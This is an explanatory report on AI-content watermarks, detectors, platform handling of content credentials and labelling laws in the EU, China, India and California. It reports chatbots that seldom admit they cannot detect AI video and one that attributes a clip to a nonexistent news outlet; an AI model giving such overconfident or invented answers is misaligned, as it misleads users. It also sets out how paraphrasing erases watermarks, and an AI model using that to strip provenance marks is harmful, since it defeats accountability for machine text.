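Anthropic began watermarking the text of its Claude models in August 2026 to comply with European law. *How Claude's text watermark works* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a version of Google's SynthID-Text. A random number normally settles a choice between, say, "overcast" and "grey". The watermarking software replaces it with a number computed from the key and the preceding words. Unlike the green list, this method does not favour any fixed group of words. Anthropic compares it to a board game in which the players take their moves from the digits of pi instead of from dice. The game feels the same, but someone who knows pi could recognise afterwards where the moves came from.

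Anthropic reports that watermarking has no effect on quality. It cites the SynthID-Text paper, in which Google DeepMind watermarked some of its Gemini chatbot's answers and found no significant difference in users' ratings.

By December 2026 the marks covered Claude's current models and many older ones, according to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. Few people can check for them, because the detector is in private preview for organisations such as regulators, police forces, news media, fact-checkers, researchers and European civil society groups, and for some business customers. Marta Lind, the baker in the invented example about writing software, could not run Harbour Daily's article through it herself, though a journalist who took up her case might be able to.

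Outsiders must also take the company's word that the mark is there. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) tried to confirm it without the key by asking Claude thousands of times to copy a number and then choose one of four fruits. If a key influences the choice, Claude's preference among the fruits should shift with the digits it has just copied.

Ten versions of the test found no watermark in the output of Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic says it marks. One possible reason is that a watermark can be inactive on words that repeat the prompt, which are the words the test examined. Desyatirikov demonstrated this effect on an open model.

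A redesigned test found a strong shift in Fable, of 0.57 on a scale where two Claude models that were not yet marked scored 0.07 and 0.12. But Fable refused 44% of the requests, and the refusals clustered around certain digits, which broke a rule Desyatirikov had set in advance, so the verdict was inconclusive. After Anthropic started marking the other two models, one of them showed a similar shift with no refusals, which favours a watermark as the explanation. However, an open model without any watermark produced a shift of 0.59 in the same kind of test.

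### How much of a text watermark survives rewriting

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 measured how rewriting affects text watermarks. *SemField* (2026) set each detector to wrongly flag 1% of unwatermarked texts, then counted how many watermarked texts it still caught after another language model had rewritten them.

| Generator | Watermark | Caught before rewriting | Caught after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
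| Llama 3.2 1B | Green list | 99.6% | 8.2% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | SynthID-Text | 100% | 6.8% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | Green list | 99.6% | 9.8% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | SynthID-Text | 99.8% | 6.4% |

A detector that guessed would catch 1%, so very little of the watermark is left. Older, more limited paraphrasing programs did less damage with the Llama model. Between 47% and 84% of texts with a green-list watermark remained detectable, as did between 18% and 59% of those with SynthID-Text. *SemField* introduces a rival watermark, which creates a conflict of interest, but studies that don't introduce one also find that paraphrasing makes existing watermarks harder to detect.

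Tamim and Khan (2026), in *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness*, asked whether a detected watermark would stand up as evidence in an American court. They tested two green-list schemes and an open-source version of SynthID-Text. After paraphrasing, the detector missed every text it had initially caught under the green-list schemes, and 58 of 59 under SynthID-Text.

These figures are less conclusive than they look. The detectors missed 70% to 83% of the marked texts before any paraphrasing, so the 100 successful removals for one scheme came from repeatedly rewriting only nine original texts. Kirchenbauer and colleagues measured a 98% detection rate, which suggests that the set-up here was weak from the beginning. WaterPark, a 2025 study of ten watermarks, is a better guide. According to Tamim and Khan's summary of it, detection of SynthID-Text fell from 99.8% to 49.8% after moderate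 paraphrasing, and one pass through ChatGPT brought detection below 30% for every scheme.

All these tests used open models and public versions of the software. Google's and Anthropic's own detectors may do better, but *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (2026) cites a proof that no strong watermark can survive unlimited rewriting. Intuitively, a second model that can reword the content freely need not keep any of the word choices that carry the watermark.

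A republication pipeline can therefore erase a text watermark in ordinary operation, even if the operator does not intend to or know that the watermark exists. For example, if a site's software paraphrases a marked article to avoid a copyright complaint, it also removes the watermark.

Watermarks are easier to detect after rewriting if the rewriting model embeds the same mark. *ByteMark* (2026) measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a marked text scores higher than an unmarked one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. AUROC was 0.835 when the rewriting model did not embed the mark and 0.989 when it did.

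A new mark identifies the last model to handle the text, and earlier models drop out of the record. That would have been useful in the case of BNN Breaking, where the question was who had altered an accurate court report. It would be misleading on an article that a newspaper reporter wrote in full and a marked model later translated. Anthropic confirms that translations carry the full mark, because Claude chooses every word.

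### Detectors that work without a key

If a site uses a model that doesn't mark its output, or rewrites a marked text with one, investigators must rely on software that looks for the habits of machine prose. Anthropic gives the example of AI models using the word "quietly" more than one would expect. Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai sell such detectors, and NewsGuard relies on Pangram to find content farms.

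Makers of AI-text detectors advertise near-perfect results. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) lists their claims, including 99.98% accuracy on AI-generated text for a version of Pangram and 99.39% for a version of GPTZero. Epoch AI, a research group, tested the versions available in June 2026. Its human sample was 495 passages by 99 authors, all from before ChatGPT. Three leading AI models wrote 297 passages from a short, plain prompt and another 297 that each imitated a particular author, based on five samples of that author's work.

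| Detector | Human passages wrongly flagged | Plain AI passages missed | Imitations missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0 of 495 | 0 of 297 | 30 of 297 (10%) |
| GPTZero | 0 of 495 | 2 of 297 | 32 of 297 (11%) |
| Originality.ai | 19 of 495 (4%) | 1 of 297 | 53 of 297 (18%) |

The advertised figures can be accurate and still mislead, because they depend on text that nobody has tried to disguise. Scientific writing was the hardest. Pangram missed 16 of the 33 scientific imitations by Google's Gemini model, though 33 is a small sample. Sixteen of Originality.ai's 19 false alarms involved fiction. A detector that correctly identifies all 495 human passages could still have a true false-alarm rate of up to about 0.6%, and somewhat more here because each author supplied several passages.

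Epoch AI did not test paraphrased articles, the main product of rewriting sites. A model that follows a human source sentence by sentence may well keep some of the source's style, so its output is probably harder to detect than an answer to a plain prompt. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) tested whether paraphrasing every document first would help an open detector, Fast-DetectGPT, spot machine text. The detector's AUROC instead fell from 0.95 to 0.81, because the paraphraser replaced the original author's habits with its own.

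Language models can also detect machine-generated text. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) reports almost no false alarms on 9,687 human-written English documents, although the false-alarm rate is higher for more recent texts. One of the models, Sol, cost $27 per 1,000 documents, against $376 for Pangram 4.1 at list prices. At that cost, a portal like MSN could afford to screen a partner's articles before licensing them.

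Asking an ordinary chatbot is much less reliable, particularly for video. NewsGuard tested ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok on clips made by OpenAI's video generator, Sora. Only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses, 10% of Gemini's and 13% of Grok's disclosed that the chatbot could not detect AI-generated content. The Decoder reports that even when the clips still had their visible Sora logo, Grok failed to recognise them as AI-generated in 30% of cases and ChatGPT in 7.5%. Grok attributed one clip to "Sora News", a nonexistent news organisation.

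### What platforms do with the marks

Content credentials do not depend on word choice or style. They work as long as every company that handles the file keeps them and shows them to the reader.

In October 2025, The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* tested whether content credentials survive republication, using one clip from Sora. Reporters confirmed that the clip's credentials contained the phrases "Created using Generative AI" and "Issued by OpenAI", then posted it with default settings. All eight platforms removed the credentials. Only YouTube added a disclosure, which viewers had to open the description to see. It labeled the clip "Altered or synthetic content" without mentioning AI.

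The test used a single video, so it cannot give a failure rate, but eight losses out of eight are hard to attribute to chance. Google, Meta and Microsoft, which own several of the platforms, sit on C2PA's steering committee. Christa Muldoon, a Google spokesperson, replied that "adoption will take time and this work is ongoing". Andrew Jenks, C2PA's executive chair, agreed that users must be able to find out how content was made and said the industry had to keep evolving its approach.

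Indicator, a publication about digital deception, ran a larger audit in the same month. Over three weeks it published 516 posts with AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169, about a third. Pinterest labelled the largest share, 55%. Google and Meta often failed to label the output of their own tools, while TikTok labelled only videos from its own generator. Andy Parsons of Adobe, a leading figure in C2PA, said many platforms read the credentials for internal purposes but do not display them.

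For its second audit, in March 2026, Indicator made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI and posted them on the same five platforms. The IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, used the results to work out which kinds of metadata each platform reads.

| Platform | Share labelled, March 2026 | Marks it recognised or missed |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | All content from Google and OpenAI; nothing from Meta |
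| Pinterest | 67% | OpenAI's credentials and Meta's tag; not Google's credentials |
| YouTube | About 50% | All content from OpenAI; missed Meta's tag |
| TikTok | About a third | Missed Meta's tag |
| Instagram | 15 of 105 images | Some images with Meta's tag; does not seem to read C2PA |

LinkedIn and Pinterest each scored two-thirds because each could read two of the three companies' marks but not the third. Meta writes an older kind of tag into its images, while Google and OpenAI use different versions of C2PA. The IPTC recommends that every AI tool write both the older tag and C2PA, which would cost almost nothing. Its managing director, Brendan Quinn, told Indicator that platforms have the talent to adopt C2PA "tomorrow; they simply need the will to prioritize it".

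Every platform except Instagram did better in March than in October, and Google applied credentials more consistently. The companies' own figures are little help in measuring this progress. Meta's *Labeling AI Content* reports that in 29 days of October 2024, users saw labels on more than 360 million items on Facebook alone, but that figure does not show how many AI-made items had no label.

Indicator's third audit covered the tools AI companies offer the public for checking their marks. In August 2026, just after laws in California and the European Union began to require such tools, Indicator and the human rights group WITNESS examined 13 providers and ran 243 tests. The testers could find no dedicated public detector for seven of the providers. Of the other six providers' tools, only one recognised every image that its own company's AI had made.

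OpenAI's tool covered only OpenAI's content at launch, and Google's tool checks for Google's content, so someone with a suspicious picture has to guess which company made it and try one tool after another. Readers who don't suspect the picture depend on the platform's label.

### Missing marks

Critics have long objected that a missing mark proves nothing about whether content is machine-generated, and developers agree. Anthropic warns that Claude's text may have no detectable mark if it is short or has been heavily edited, paraphrased or translated, and that files can lose their credentials through conversion or screenshots. OpenAI's public tool draws no conclusion when it finds no mark.

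A mark could deter dishonest operators only if its absence were suspicious. According to *From Forensics to Ecosystems*, that would require nearly all content, real and synthetic, to carry credentials and nearly every site to preserve them. The published evidence shows far lower coverage. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) cites a 2018 finding that only 3% of images online had copyright metadata, and concludes that signed metadata is more useful to creators who want recognition than to people trying to detect AI fakes.

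Supporters of C2PA have increasingly moved to this second purpose. 小寺 (2026) argues in *ウクライナで拡散するAI偽情報*, an article on the Japanese site ITmedia, that the experience of Ukraine's public broadcaster shows the standard's main job is now to prove that real footage is real. This use seems more promising because a broadcaster wants its credentials to survive and will complain when a platform strips them, whereas the maker of a fake is happy to lose them. But it would put small publishers and eyewitnesses without signing equipment at a disadvantage. Arosha Bandara, who studies AI labels at Britain's Open University, told *The Washington Post* that the risk is a world in which people must mistrust every video "until it can be positively authenticated as being real".

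Anthropic accepts that a complete rewrite removes the watermark from text, but says it is then debatable whether the text is still AI-generated. That is a fair point when a person rewrites Claude's draft in their own words. It does not hold when a pipeline uses another company's model to rewrite the draft, because the text is still machine-generated but no longer carries the mark.

### True and false content with the same marks

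Provenance marks record how content was made, so a false statement can carry the same mark as a true one. BNN Breaking placed a real photograph of Dave Fanning above its article. If a camera had signed the photograph, the signature would have passed every check even though the page defamed him, because the falsehood lay in the combination of picture and text.

Anthropic states that Claude's watermark shows only that Claude was probably involved at some point. If Claude carefully translates an accurate report, the translation carries the watermark, while a lie typed by hand has none. Readers who treat an AI label as a warning of falsehood will distrust the accurate translation and may trust the lie.

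Marks would help little against some forms of republication, such as the Pravda network's. If its translation software marked every article, the marks would show that the articles were machine-translated, which nobody disputes, but not whether a claim in them, such as the fall of a village, was true.

### False accusations and privacy

A detector can wrongly flag human writing as watermarked, and people can misunderstand a correct detection. In Tamim and Khan's tests, the SynthID-Text set-up flagged 10 of 184 paraphrased human texts (5.4%) as watermarked, while the two green-list schemes flagged none of 237. The SynthID-Text set-up was not Google's own system, but the difference shows how much the error rate depends on settings that outsiders usually cannot see.

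Critics worry more about correct detections. Masnick (2026), in *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI*, objects that a yes-or-no signal puts non-native English speakers and some disabled people, who have good reasons to use AI, in the same category as spammers. *It's not cheating, it's quiet efficiency*, from Monash University's Monash Lens, supports marking but argues that it needs a shared social understanding of what a mark means.

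Anthropic replies that light proofreading leaves too few of Claude's words for a detector to find the watermark. The green-list arithmetic supports this. If a model corrects 10 words in a 200-word text and 7 of them are green, the expected total is 102 green words, compared with 100 by chance, and z is about 0.3. But if a journalist writes an article in Ukrainian and has Claude translate it, the translation carries the full watermark. Two authors who did all their own reporting and thinking can therefore get different results, and the one working in a second language has a harder time explaining the watermark.

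Content credentials can also expose people who need anonymity. Masnick retells a scenario from a WITNESS report about a documentary filmmaker who wants to pass footage of corporate wrongdoing to reporters anonymously. Her editing software adds C2PA credentials, which her distributors require, and she entered her name, email address and country when she installed it. Unless the software keeps those details out of the manifest, the footage could identify her. WITNESS generally supports transparency rules and helped draft the European code of practice on marking, so its warning is hard to dismiss as opposition to such rules.

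Anthropic has avoided this problem by putting nothing about the user, the organisation or the conversation in its watermark or file credentials. This protects the filmmaker and also the owner of Harbour Daily. If a fact-checker found Claude's mark in the false article about rats in Lind's bakery, she would know that an Anthropic model had probably written it, but not who had published it.

Only the AI company's logs could connect the text to an account. If the company confirmed its own mark on a defamatory page, it could search its logs for the passage and ask the customer to correct it, without telling Lind the customer's name. This would work only if the company still had the logs and rewriting had not erased the mark. Anthropic and OpenAI describe no such service in their announcements.

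## Labelling laws in the European Union, China and elsewhere

Until recently, AI companies could choose whether to mark their output, and platforms could legally remove the marks. China made labels compulsory in September 2025, India in February 2026, and the European Union and California in August 2026. The Indian and Californian rules cover images, sound and video but not written text, which is most of what a republication pipeline carries. The Chinese and European rules also cover text, but only the Chinese rules require platforms to label the machine-generated text they pass on.

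### The two duties in the EU's AI Act

Article 50 of the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, sets transparency rules for providers and deployers of AI systems. A provider develops an AI system, or has somebody develop it, and offers it under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system professionally and decides how to use it. OpenAI is the provider of ChatGPT, and a news site that drafts its articles with ChatGPT is a deployer.

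Under the EU's AI Act, providers must mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable format and make them detectable as AI-generated. Deployers must tell people when they publish a deepfake, which the act defines as AI-generated or AI-altered image, audio or video content that resembles real people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. They must also disclose when AI has generated or altered text they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest.

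The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the act means, but regulators will probably follow them. The guidelines define public interest broadly, to include politics, the courts, public health, consumer safety and science. BNN Breaking's article about the Irish trial would have needed a label, and so would Harbour Daily's false story about rats in Marta Lind's bakery. The photograph of Dave Fanning would not have needed one, because it was genuine and therefore not a deepfake.

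The provider's duty to mark output generally applies to AI rewriting. The guidelines require marks on summaries and on paraphrases that change a text's "style, structure and meaning" beyond minor correction. Elsewhere they treat a material change of style as enough, which counts against a supplier who argues that its tool changes only the words and keeps the meaning. A company that sells a writing tool built on another firm's model is itself a provider. It may rely on the model's marks but remains responsible if they are missing. An operator that builds its own rewriting tool, as BNN's founder claimed to have done, is both provider and deployer.

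Machine translation is exempt from marking because the guidelines count it as a minor alteration. The exemption suits honest newsrooms, but it also covers much of what the Pravda network does. It is less clear whether machine translations need a visible label. The Commission gives a human-reviewed translation as an example of text that needs no label, which suggests that an unreviewed one does.

### When the duties began

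The EU amended its AI Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, published in its Official Journal on 24 July (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). The omnibus moved the deadlines for high-risk AI systems to 2027 and 2028 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). Article 50 kept its original date, except for generative systems that were already on the market (Lewis Silkin, *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light*, 2026).

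| Duty | Who has it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Mark the output of systems placed on the market on or after 2 August 2026 | Provider | 2 August 2026 |
| Mark the output of older systems | Provider | 2 December 2026 |
| Label deepfakes and text on matters of public interest | Deployer | 2 August 2026 |

Articles published before 2 August do not need labels, so content farms can leave their archives unlabelled. An article generated in July but published in September must be labelled.

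### The code of practice and its signatories

The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which independent experts drafted, turns these duties into practical steps. According to the law firm Morais Leitão (2026), the Commission judged the code adequate on 8 July, and the AI Board, which represents the member states, agreed the next day. Companies that sign can therefore use it to show that they comply.

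The first part requires providers to mark files with at least signed metadata and an invisible watermark. Text on a web page cannot carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and text shorter than 200 tokens needs no mark. News alerts, headlines and one-sentence accusations are therefore exempt, and longer articles can lose the watermark when another model rewrites them.

Providers must also offer a free detector. Because detectors for text watermarks are less reliable, providers may restrict them to verified experts, such as journalists, regulators and researchers. Anyone who uses a detector can ask for the result as a signed file with a timestamp and a code that identifies the content. A fact-checker could pass this file on to a regulator. Tech Policy Press' *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* notes that no widely accepted benchmarks exist yet, so providers will at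 first test their own marks.

Signatories must keep existing metadata when their systems process a file, and must prohibit their customers from removing it. They are only encouraged to preserve it on any platform or search engine they run. In the tests described in the previous section, most metadata losses occurred on platforms and search engines.

The second part of the code applies to deployers. The label must contain the capital letters "AI" and be visible without a click, for example near the headline. The Commission supplies free icons with the words "generated" and "modified", because people in user tests found icons with words clearer. A signatory that receives a substantiated report of a missing label must review it and correct the problem without undue delay.

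By 18 November 2026, 266 organisations had signed the EU's AI content labelling code, according to the European Commission's list (2026). The part on marking had 103 signatories and the part on labelling had 219, so 56 organisations had signed both. Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic had signed only the part on marking, and Apple, Amazon and xAI had signed neither. *Google Signs EU AI Content Labeling Code Ahead of AI Act* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported Google's decision to sign in July. The signatories for labelling include Lufthansa, the National Bank of Romania, the Lithuanian news sites Delfi and 15min, and several Greek news sites.

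Google writes headlines for Discover and Microsoft runs MSN, so both may be deployers as well as providers. Neither has signed up to the rules for labels that readers see. Not signing is not a breach, but the European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026) explains that companies that do not sign must show by other means that they comply, and may receive more requests for information.

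### The exception for reviewed text

A deployer may publish AI-generated text on matters of public interest without a label if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The reasoning is that readers need less warning about how a text was produced if someone has checked it and takes responsibility for it.

Suppose Harbour Daily adds a page that names an editor-in-chief, Jonas Reed. Reed is a real person with a working email address, and he is paid €100 a month for the use of his name. The plugin still imports, rewrites and posts every story by itself, and Reed reads none of them.

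Harbour Daily has to label its stories, even though somebody now nominally holds editorial responsibility for them, because they have not had human review. The European Commission defines human review as a deliberate examination of a text's substance by someone with relevant knowledge, with fact-checking as the minimum. A written editorial policy, a spelling check, an automated review or a cursory approval does not count, so the stories would still need labels if Reed clicked "approve" on each one without reading it.

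Even Reed's editorial responsibility is doubtful, because Reed selects nothing. Under the guidelines, the term should fit existing EU media law, where it means effective control over the selection and organisation of a publication's content.

Even if Reed read every story carefully, the site could lose the exception by running an AI tool that rewrites headlines after he signs off. Under the guidelines, any substantive change by AI after the review ends the exception. Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update* (2026) also advises companies to review their contracts with journalists and distributors, so that the duty to label falls on whoever makes the decisions.

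A respected newspaper can fail the test too. No editor at the *Chicago Sun-Times* had seen the section in which it printed a list of nonexistent novels. In the EU, the newspaper's reputation would not have made up for the missing review, though it is debatable whether a summer reading list is a matter of public interest.

### What a regulator could ask for

It is harder to prove that Reed does not read the content. When the code was still a draft, HSF Kramer's *Transparency obligations for AI-generated content under the EU AI Act* (2026) predicted that publishers relying on the exception would need documented procedures as evidence of human oversight. The final code asks signatories to identify the responsible person and describe the staff and measures assigned to review, which Harbour Daily could do in an afternoon. It expressly does not require them to document individual reviews. Established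 media companies can rely on their existing procedures if they are already subject to editorial standards and to a regulatory or self-regulatory system.

This leniency probably protects the press. If every review were recorded, a government hostile to a newspaper could demand the records and learn who had handled a sensitive story and when. But the same rule makes a false claim of review hard to disprove.

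A regulator still has ways to test the claim. Under the EU's general rules on product safety and market surveillance, it can demand documents and data and inspect business premises without notice. It could ask for:

- the publishing system's own logs, which usually show who opened a draft, when, and what they changed;
- the editor's contract, pay and working hours;
- drafts that the editor rejected, since someone with real control over thousands of machine-written stories should have turned some down;
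- notes, emails or calls that show how someone checked a disputed fact;
- the number of articles published per reviewer.

The last item may be enough by itself. One site in NewsGuard's 2023 study published about 1,200 articles a day, which would give a single editor working eight hours without a break 24 seconds for each. Outsiders can sometimes supply the evidence, such as an article that still contains a chatbot's error message.

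The exception can also help victims. The guidelines recommend that whoever holds editorial responsibility publish their identity and contact details, and signatories other than established media companies must publish at least the contact details. People like Lind would then know where to send a complaint, although the contact may be a company or a job title rather than a named individual.

### Aggregators and answer engines

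Article 50 does not cover an aggregator that only passes content on. The guidelines exclude hosting services, online platforms and broadcasters that distribute AI content made by third parties, because they have no authority over the AI system that produced it. The guidelines "strongly encourage" these companies to preserve marks and labels. If BNN published its article today, it would have to label the article and should take steps, for example in its contract with MSN, to keep the label visible there. Microsoft would have no duty of its own under Article 50.

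The DSA imposes a related duty on very large platforms and search engines to reduce the risks their services create for society. One measure it suggests is prominently marking realistic false images, audio and video, whatever software made them, but this measure does not cover text.

An aggregator's position changes when its own software writes the text. A headline that Google generates for Discover reaches many unrelated readers and often states a fact about public affairs, such as "US reverses foreign drone ban". Google is then probably a deployer that must label the headline unless someone reviews it. For very short text, the code allows a notice in the app's interface, but the guidelines rule out notices that users can easily overlook, such as those hidden in layers of menus. The AI notice that MobileSyrup found behind "See more" in 2025 would hardly have met that standard.

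Answers shown to only one person mostly fall outside the duty to label text. The Commission regards a chatbot's news summary as unpublished if only the user who asked for it can see it. Apple's notification summaries, which the phone generates for its owner, seem to be exempt for the same reason. Google's AI Overviews are harder to classify because each search produces a new text, but thousands of people who type the same words may see nearly the same claim, and they asked for search results, not a summary. The classification makes little practical difference, since Google already puts the heading "AI Overview" above the text. The separate marking duty applies to answers of more than minimal length, even if only one person sees them.

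### Who enforces Article 50

Each member state designates market surveillance authorities, which also enforce EU product rules. The European Commission's AI Office supervises providers that build a system on their own general-purpose model, such as OpenAI with ChatGPT. A national authority would normally supervise a rewriting site.

Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation may complain, so the Electronic Frontier Foundation would not have to prove damage before reporting a site that invents its staff. A complaint can lead to an order or a fine, but not to compensation. A label also does not make a false statement lawful. The guidelines require authorities to assess legality separately, and the Munich judges held that the AI Act did not displace the publishers' civil claims against Google.

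Fines can reach the higher of €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two, and most operators of content farms are small. Brown Brothers Media, which earns about $200,000 a month on the rough estimate given earlier, could be fined at most around $72,000, or eleven days' income. A site that earns €20,000 a year could be fined no more than €600. The risk of losing Google's traffic deters such operators far more.

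The rules also apply to deployers abroad that foresee an audience in the EU, as BNN presumably did when it supplied articles to MSN. Collecting a fine from a Hong Kong office address would be as hard as collecting damages. No authority appears to have announced a fine under Article 50 by early December 2026, four months after it took effect.

### China's labelling measures

China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content took effect on 1 September 2025, together with a mandatory technical standard. Four agencies issued them, led by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator. The measures distinguish between visible labels, which people can see or hear, and embedded labels, which are stored in a file's data.

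| Who | Duty |
|---|---|
| Services that generate content | Add a visible label to content such as chatbot text, synthetic voices and realistic images; embed a label in the file with the service's name or code and a reference number |
| Platforms that distribute content | Check uploaded files for embedded labels, show users a notice, and add the platform's own details to the file's data |
| App stores | Ask whether an app generates content and, if so, check its labelling before listing it |
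| Users | Declare AI-generated content when they post it and use the platform's labelling tool |

Platforms have to distinguish three levels of certainty. If a file contains an embedded label, the platform tells users that the content is AI-generated. If there is no such label but the person posting the file declares that AI made it, the platform describes the content as possibly AI-generated. If there is neither an embedded label nor a declaration but the platform finds a visible label or other traces of generation, it describes the content as suspected to be AI-generated.

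The third level is the main difference from European law. Under it, a portal in MSN's position could not rely on its partner's failure to disclose machine writing if its own software found signs of it. The rule also gives platforms a reason to label too much. Detection software sometimes flags human writing, and a writer whose article is labelled "suspected" has to persuade the platform that she wrote it. The measures have no exception like the European one for text that an editor has reviewed.

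A service may give a user a copy without a visible label on request if it explains the user's own duty to label and, for at least six months, keeps a record of who received the copy. Nobody may maliciously delete, alter, forge or hide a label, or supply tools for doing so. This ban would cover a company that sells software for removing marks, but it is less clear whether it would cover an ordinary rewriting tool that removes a watermark without anyone intending it.

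### The Cyberspace Administration's campaigns

The CAC enforces its rules largely through campaigns, in which platforms have to clean up a certain kind of content within a few months and the agency publishes the totals. In April 2025, before the measures took effect, it began a campaign against the misuse of AI, whose targets included missing labels. After the first phase, it reported that it had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products, including apps and chatbots, removed more than 960,000 items and penalised about 3,700 accounts.

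In February 2026 China's internet regulator reported that platforms had penalised 13,421 accounts and removed more than 543,000 items in a campaign against unlabelled AI content. Around the same time, it took action against three services, including the video editor Jianying, for failing to apply the labelling rules properly. Action against toolmakers may matter more than the removals, since one change to a popular editor affects every video exported from it.

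These totals come from the agency itself and do not show how much AI content it missed, or how many items were harmful only because they lacked a label. The CAC's counts combine fabricated disaster videos, celebrity impersonations and other material the agency considers harmful, so they are better evidence of the scale of its effort than of compliance.

### India and California

India amended its rules for online intermediaries on 10 February 2026, effective 20 February. The amendment covers "synthetically generated information", meaning audio or visual material that depicts people or events in a way that people could mistake for reality. Services that create it must add a prominent label and, where technically feasible, permanent metadata. An earlier draft would have required the label to cover at least 10% of the image, but the government dropped this requirement. Social media companies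 with more than five million registered users in India must ask users whether an upload is synthetic, take technical steps to verify the answer, and label the item if it is synthetic.

A company that knowingly tolerates violations risks losing its safe harbour, the protection from liability for what users post. The amendment also gives companies three hours, down from 36, to obey a court or government order to remove unlawful content.

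California's AI Transparency Act has applied since 2 August 2026, seven months later than first planned. Providers of image, video and audio generators with more than a million monthly users must embed provenance information in what their systems produce, offer users a visible label, and supply a free detection tool. The penalty for a violation is $5,000 a day.

A second Californian law, AB 853, adds duties from 1 January 2027 for large online platforms, meaning social media, file-sharing and mass messaging services and search engines with more than two million monthly users. They must detect provenance data that follows a widely adopted standard, show users that it exists and let them inspect it. They may not knowingly remove it where keeping it is technically feasible. All eight platforms in a 2025 test by *The Washington Post* removed the credentials from the newspaper's video, and under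 the law the large ones could not continue to do so. From 2028, camera and phone makers must let buyers choose to record such data.

| | EU | China | India | California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written text | Covered | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Distributing platforms | No duty under Article 50 | Check, label and flag suspected AI content | Large ones obtain and verify users' declarations | Large ones keep and show provenance data from 2027 |
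| Exception for text that a person reviewed | Yes | No | Not needed | Not needed |
| Main sanction | Fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | Orders and penalties under other laws | Loss of protection from liability | $5,000 per violation per day |

AB 853 would have little effect on a news pipeline. It would preserve a photograph's provenance data on Facebook, but a portal like MSN may not fit any of the law's four categories, and the law does not cover the text of articles.

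### Compelled speech

In the United States, the objection to mandatory labels is that the state may not dictate what people write. In 2024 California required labels on certain deceptive AI content about elections, including parodies. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody of a Kamala Harris campaign advertisement, sued. In *Kohls v. Bonta*, a federal judge blocked most of the law that October, partly because a label of the required size would have filled the screen of Kohls's video. The judge struck the law down the following year.

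Supporters of labels can point to *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), in which the Supreme Court allowed the state to require factual, uncontroversial disclosures in advertising. "AI generated this image" is clearly factual, but *Zauderer* concerned commercial speech, which does not include news articles. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Court protected the right to hand out anonymous political leaflets, and a writer could argue that she has a similar right not to disclose how she produced her text. An American version of the EU's rule on text would probably be struck down. California's two newer laws are more likely to survive a constitutional challenge because they regulate toolmakers and platforms and mostly leave speakers alone.

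European law allows more restrictions on speech if they are proportionate. The editorial exception is the EU's best answer to the free-speech objection, because a publisher that doesn't want to label an article can avoid doing so by reading it. The remaining danger is that an official has to decide whether an editor has read carefully enough. The code does not require a record of each review, which reduces that danger but weakens enforcement.

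### The cost to small publishers

A label is easy to add, but it may make readers trust the article less. In experiments published in 2024, Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi found that people in Britain and the United States rated headlines labelled as AI-generated as less accurate, even when the headlines were true or written by a person. A local site that labels its machine-drafted council reports may therefore lose readers to one that hides its use of AI.

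The alternative is to review everything. If the site publishes 20 such reports a day and an editor needs ten minutes for each, checking them all takes three hours and twenty minutes, close to half a working day. A national newspaper can spare that time more easily than a newsroom of two.

Defenders reply that the rules take size into account. The European Commission (2026) simplified the second draft of the code to reduce the burden, the icons are free, and signatories' internal procedures need only be proportionate to their resources. About half of the roughly 190 organisations that had signed by the end of July were small and recent companies. Defenders' more basic reply is that checking facts before publication has always been part of publishing news, and that a site that cannot spare ten minutes to check a report about a named person leaves that person to bear the consequences of any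 mistake. The objection about lost readers is stronger, and only enforcement against the sites that ignore the rule would answer it.

### Labels as a tool of censorship

Labels can help a government find and punish speakers. In China, the embedded label identifies the service and gives the content a reference number, and internet services must know their users' real identities. An agency that dislikes an item may therefore be able to trace it to a person. The CAC also decides what counts as harmful, and its campaigns remove both unlabelled and politically unwelcome content through the same platforms. In India, digital rights groups have objected more to the three-hour deadline than to the label. A platform that has three hours to judge an order, and may lose its legal protection if it refuses, will usually delete the post.

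The EU guidelines distinguish between the artificial origin of content and the identity of its creator, and advise companies not to process information about the creator in order to mark content. A European mark should therefore show that a model wrote a leaflet, but not who asked for it.

The same protection covers Harbour Daily's owner. Under Chinese rules, an intact label on the false article about the bakery might lead to the account that generated it. In Europe, Lind's lawyer would have to ask a court to order the writing service to disclose the customer's details. This process is slower, and the records may no longer exist, but a judge would examine each request before the customer was identified.
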